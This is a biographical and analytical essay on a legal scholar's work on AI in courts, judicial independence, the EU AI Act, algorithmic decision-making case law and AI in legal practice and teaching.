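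The chapter's definition leaves out governments, and writers on digital constitutionalism have generally paid more attention to companies. This is a strange imbalance for a school named after constitutions. Public authorities may use technology similar to that of platforms to decide whom to target, and the consequences, such as a refused benefit or an arrest, can be more serious than a closed account. Two of Gentile's shorter works deal with public authorities.

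In 2023, Gentile and the EU law scholar Melanie Fink wrote about how Article 41 of the EU Charter, the right to good administration, applies when authorities use algorithms. Article 41 entitles people to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them, to see their file and to receive reasons. If an official does not know why a system flagged someone as a risk, it will be hard for the official to give reasons and for the person to answer them. Article 41's wording covers only EU institutions and bodies. National authorities that apply EU law have similar duties under unwritten general principles, so a claimant's position may depend partly on which authority used the algorithm.

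The other, from 2024, concerns police facial recognition in the United Kingdom. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a watchlist. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. The judgment did not ban the technology, and police forces continued to use it. People who walk past a camera may never know they were scanned, so clear limits set in advance matter more than a right to complain afterwards.

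### Policy work

Gentile gave evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021 and later made a further submission with Murray. In 2025 she gave evidence with Woods, who helped to develop the proposal for a statutory duty of care that influenced the UK's Online Safety Act.

In March 2025 *The Conversation* published an article on American and European approaches to AI safety. Essex lists Gentile and Pollicino as its authors, although reposted versions name only Pollicino.

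Her current policy research is part of EXPRESS2, a project studying the idea of a European social contract, or what people in Europe and their institutions owe one another. She wrote a report on digitisation for the project in 2026.

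## AI in courts and in legal practice

A court that uses AI to allocate cases, search case law or draft judgments depends on the people who build and run the system. *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence* (2022), an essay from Gentile's stay in Florence, considers what this dependence means for judges. In EU law, judicial independence is both external, meaning that judges are free from outside pressure, especially from the government, and internal, meaning that they are impartial between the parties.

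### Who controls the court's software

The Court of Justice asks whether the rules governing a court leave people with reasonable doubts about its independence. It does not need proof that a minister has interfered in a case. Poland, for example, lowered the retirement age for judges and let the justice minister decide who could stay on. In *Commission v Poland* (2019), the Court found a breach because judges who wanted to keep working had a reason to please the minister.

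Gentile applied this reasoning to technology, arguing that a government could influence judgments without contacting a judge, through the data centres a court uses, the choice of training data or the design of the algorithm. She concluded that neither the government nor parliament should provide AI systems for courts, and that private providers should be free from state influence. She also worried that foreign states might spy on courts through providers based abroad.

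Even simple software can pose this danger, as Poland's experience shows. Since 2018, a system run by the justice ministry has assigned cases to judges, supposedly at random. The ministry at first refused to publish the algorithm, so nobody outside the ministry could check whether the draw was fair.

A complete ban on government systems would be hard to apply, however. In Estonia, an agency under the justice ministry runs the courts' information system, and ministries elsewhere have similar roles. Without these ministries, most courts would have to rely on private companies, which have their own interests. It may be more realistic to let judges decide what the system must do and to publish enough information for outsiders to test it.

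Courts will also need technicians, and Gentile wanted their independence guaranteed too. This follows from her main argument, since a judge's job security offers little protection if the ministry can dismiss the person who adjusts the software. She also suggested that judges and technicians share liability for harm caused by AI, but warned that liability rules can put pressure on judges. It is difficult to impose liability without that pressure, because a judge who may have to pay for following the software, or for ignoring it, has a personal stake in the decision. State liability would compensate the victim without creating that stake.

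Others go further than Gentile. Górski (2023) quotes her alongside Nowotko, who thinks a court that issues judgments through an AI system cannot be independent. Bustos Gisbert, in *Judicial Independence in European Constitutional Law*, finds a third dimension of judicial independence in recent European case law, a right of judges to their own independence. Such a right might help a judge challenge an AI system imposed by a ministry.

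The essay discusses internal independence more briefly. In *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence*, Stolper argues that a court may seem partial if the parties do not know what role AI played, or if the judge relies on it too heavily.

### The AI Act's rules on courts

Gentile wrote the essay while the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, was still a proposal. The proposal classed AI for courts as high-risk, so providers and users would have to meet specific duties. She objected that the category was unclear, that governments and foreign companies could be providers, and that some of the supervisory bodies were not guaranteed independence from the state. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and answered some of these objections.

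Annex III, point 8, covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to facts. A tool for searching case law can therefore be high-risk. But Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work, and the preamble excludes purely administrative tasks such as anonymising judgments. It is debatable whether software that summarises precedents for a judge only does preparatory work.

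The rules on supervision are much better than Gentile feared. Article 70 requires the national authorities to act independently and impartially. Under Article 74, the supervisor of AI systems used in courts must be a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions, and its work must not affect the independence of judges.

She had also worried about "notified bodies", which certify products, but this concern was misplaced from the start because Article 43, like the original proposal, lets providers of court systems assess their own compliance. This removes one route for state influence, but it also means that a court may start using a system that no outside body has certified.

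Her main criticism still applies to the final text, which allows a public authority to be a provider and does not stop a justice ministry from designing the system that its country's judges use. The text also allows foreign providers.

Gentile had asked how much judges would need to know about AI. The AI Act requires institutions to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) notes that courts may give this task to the judges who use the systems. This protects judges from outside interference, but it means they must spot faults in a tool they have come to rely on.

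Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the institution that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Her essay had not discussed this right. A litigant could learn that software had assessed the evidence, though not necessarily who chose its training data.

Courts do not yet have to meet most of these duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main duties for systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which was, so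 a litigant who relied on Article 86 now might not succeed.

### Estonia's courts

*Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023), a policy brief, drew on a workshop in Tartu in March 2023 with judges, officials and academics. It made clear that Estonia was not building a robot judge for small claims, despite newspaper reports that it was.

Supreme Court participants were positive about digital tools, which had taken over repetitive work and left judges more time for difficult cases. Some lower-court judges found paper more efficient because the information system kept malfunctioning. One participant said that digitisation created a form of peer pressure that affected judges' decisions. Such pressure is a subtler threat than a minister's interference, because judges may start to follow colleagues without anyone intending it.

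A Supreme Court judge said that human judges are black boxes too, since nobody can read their minds. Participants broadly agreed, but thought that a judge can at least give reasons, while explanations from AI are more complex.

Cantero Gamito and Gentile recommended reliable infrastructure, research on how to build procedural principles into software, and continued human involvement. They also wanted automated systems to be independent of outside influence, but left open what independence means for a machine. The 2022 essay suggests answering this by looking at the people who control the machine.

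They also discussed technical standards, which are detailed specifications for how systems are designed and tested. Standards could make court software more consistent and easier to audit, but may fit some legal traditions poorly and strengthen a few dominant suppliers. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, partly to get the standards ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

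Gentile returned to the subject in a 2026 paper listed by the University of Essex, "Squaring the Circle? Reconciling Artificial Justice and Judicial Independence in the EU".

### Can AI fix slow and unpopular courts?

Gentile's chapter in the Oxford handbook on digital constitutionalism, *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* (2026), which she had largely finished by March 2024, describes two crises. Courts are slow and overloaded, and politicians and newspapers attack judges for their decisions, as when a British headline called three of them "Enemies of the People". She argued that AI solves neither problem.

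She accepted that automation could speed up decisions but doubted that the public would benefit soon. People without good internet access may find digital courts harder to use. The UK has spent heavily on digitising its courts, but the work is late and legal aid has shrunk. Standardised decisions may also fail to reflect what is unusual about a case.

Some of this evidence does not fully support the conclusion. She wrote that the UK had cut legal aid to finance digitisation, but the largest cuts came in 2013, before the main court reform programme began. The chapter itself mentions reports that China's "smart courts" reduced their backlog. The Estonian brief cites an official factsheet showing that the average length of a civil case fell from 156 days to 99 in five years. That figure does not isolate the effect of technology, and little of the technology was AI, but it suggests that digital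 tools can help a well-run system.

Her argument about public distrust is better. Predictable courts are less able to adapt the law to new abuses of power and easier for the other branches of government to control, even if critics of unpredictable judges might welcome an algorithm that treats similar cases alike. Litigants will still dispute the results, and an opaque system makes them harder to challenge. She compared the use of algorithms in court with video refereeing in football, which was meant to end arguments about decisions but led to new ones about the video referee.

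Gentile doubted the common compromise of limiting AI to administrative work and leaving judging to humans, because she thought a strict separation "close to impossible". A judge may react differently to a witness on a screen, for example, so the choice to hold a video hearing may not be purely administrative. Her evidence came from studies of remote teaching and meetings, not of courts, so the effect on judgments is uncertain. Case allocation is a better example, because it can determine who judges the case. The AI Act nevertheless relies on the distinction between administration and judging when it excludes purely administrative tasks from the high-risk rules.

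The opposing case, in favour of AI in courts, is strongest for people who now get no justice. Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, argues in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* that online courts could make the law accessible to people who cannot afford the present system. Someone might submit a claim on a tablet and get a first decision from an algorithm. AllahRakha, Al Fatih and colleagues (2026) also report that AI makes courts more efficient and accessible, though they want strict regulation.

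England already has a modest version in its online service for money claims. When a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, software sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. This is hard to object to if the software follows fixed rules that anyone can check. Gentile described automated systems in general as opaque, which is too broad. Her objections are stronger where the software weighs evidence, or where asking for a judge is too slow or expensive to be a real option.

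### How courts have judged algorithms

Courts also decide whether other people's use of algorithms is lawful. Gentile contrasted one judgment that she thought understated the risks of algorithms with three that used existing law to control those risks.

| Decision | What the algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016) | Estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending for a judge | Permitted, with warnings |
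| French Constitutional Council (2018) | Could take administrative decisions alone | Law upheld because of its safeguards |
| Italian Council of State, no. 2270/2019 | Assigned teachers to schools | Unlawful |
| *Ligue des droits humains* (Court of Justice, 2022) | Screened airline passengers' data | EU directive upheld, but read narrowly |

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer in a car that had been used in a shooting. The sentencing judge looked at a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that this was unfair because COMPAS took account of his sex and its developer kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, partly because he would have received the same sentence without the score, but it required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method.

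Gentile regretted that the court had not done more about transparency. Her criticism is fair, because a warning that information is missing does not give the judge that information. Still, the score has to be compared with what a judge would do without it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, therefore covers the biases of human judges as well as the fairness of the tools.

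The French case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main rule on automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. France had used the last exception to allow automated administrative decisions.

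The Constitutional Council accepted the law because the authority had to disclose that it used an algorithm and be able to explain in detail how it worked, and because people could go to court. It also ruled out algorithms that rewrite their own rules without human control.

Gentile described Article 22 of the GDPR as a right to opt out. The Court of Justice read it more strictly in *SCHUFA* (2023), as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. It also held that a credit score can be the automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily. The GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing, but a parallel EU directive has a similar rule, so Loomis might have had a stronger case in the EU.

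In Italy, an algorithm assigned teachers with high scores to distant schools while others with lower scores got places near home. The Council of State welcomed automation in principle but required algorithms to be comprehensible and open to full review by a judge. This algorithm did not meet those requirements because nobody could explain its illogical results.

*Ligue des droits humains* is the most important of the four for Gentile's work on remedies. The Court of Justice said that the opacity of AI can make it impossible to know why a program flagged a passenger, which might deprive the passenger of the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees. Like the French Council, the Court rejected systems that change their own criteria without human review.

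Gentile preferred the European approach, but the four cases are not closely comparable. A human judge sentenced Loomis, while the French and Italian cases concerned decisions that software could make by itself, so stricter scrutiny would be expected in those cases. Gentile recognised that legislation can protect many more people than judgments, which settle individual disputes.

### Artificial law

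Gentile's *Human Law, Human Lawyers and the Emerging AI Faith* (2024) focuses on lawyers rather than judges, who were the subject of her earlier work. She had already discussed lawyers in a 2023 post, *LawGPT?* In the 2024 paper, she compared the enthusiasm for legal AI to a new religion. She uses the term "artificial law" for legal output produced when legal texts, data and code interact, such as a contract drafted by a language model.

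Human law gets its authority from the institutions that make it and the procedures they follow. Gentile argued that artificial law has a "mixed" authority, because its content also depends on data, algorithms and the people who program them. Courts can test whether a statute is valid, but they have no established test for a dataset. Artificial law is also opaque, so people may be unable to find out why a system reached a legal conclusion.

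One objection to Gentile's concept is that an AI draft has no authority. A contract binds people because they agree to it, and a judgment because a judge issues it, whoever wrote the first version. On this view, the software is more like a trainee or a textbook than a parliament. The concept works better where people cannot realistically check the software's output, or where an authority applies that output automatically. In those cases the person who signs is formally responsible, but the software largely determines the result.

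She also argued that AI tools lack what makes a lawyer more than a supplier of legal answers. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, follow professional ethics, and have duties to the court. An English court said in 1993 that a solicitor must be someone who can be "trusted to the ends of the earth".

### Legal skill and legitimacy

Some of the article's claims about what AI can do have aged quickly. Gentile wrote that AI tools could "at most" predict likely sequences of words and would struggle to think like lawyers. Mik (2026), a law professor in Hong Kong, likewise argues that language models do not reason and should not interpret contracts. But how a model produces an answer does not show how good the answer is.

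In a 2026 Stanford study, 16 American law professors wrote answers to 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, then compared answers without knowing which came from AI. According to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, they preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons and flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. Many of the questions required judgment and had no single right answer, though answering students differs from advising a client whose facts are incomplete.

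Weaker or badly designed systems have produced worse results. The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* describes a 2025 study in which a chatbot for law students kept giving inaccurate feedback.

Gentile was right that invented citations were a problem. Her example was an American lawyer who filed non-existent cases supplied by ChatGPT, and the same has since happened in English courts. MBL Seminars' *Large Language Models*, a notice for a legal training course, mentions 25 fictitious authorities in *Bandla v SRA*. It also cites *Ayinde v Haringey*, in which the High Court warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings. These cases show that people file AI output without checking it, but they don't show how often current models invent sources, because correct citations attract no attention.

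Her claims about legitimacy do not depend on such errors. Even if a system gave better legal advice than any lawyer, someone would still have to answer for its mistakes, and a court cannot strike software off the roll of solicitors. Clients would also need to know whether the system served their interests or those of the company that sold it. Gentile saw that better models would make the issue more pressing, because society would then have to decide whether it still wanted human lawyers.

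Legislation could settle part of this, for example by making providers liable and imposing duties of confidentiality on them. Losing a trusted human adviser also matters less to someone who never had one. Nenadic notes in *The new era of lawyerless contracting* that customisable tools for drafting contracts are now available to the general public. Many of their users would otherwise rely on a standard form or have no advice.

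### Teaching with flawed contracts

Gentile has also helped to test a way of teaching law using AI's mistakes. *Teaching contract law with large language models* (2025), by Hansen, Fejos, Zeng and Gentile, describes a tutorial for first-year law students at Essex. The students used a language model to draft gym membership contracts and then criticised the drafts under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which protects consumers against unfair terms. The students were partly responsible for the mistakes because the drafts depended on their instructions.

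The study drew on surveys before and after the tutorial and on the teachers' reflections. Hansen and colleagues found that the flawed drafts made students more engaged and helped them to learn by criticising errors. The exercise also showed that some students gave the model poor instructions. Surveys and reflections are better evidence of engagement than of how much law the students learned. Measuring their learning would require comparing them with students taught the same topic in the usual way. The method may become harder to use as models improve, because a first-year student will struggle to find the unfair term in a contract that is nearly right.
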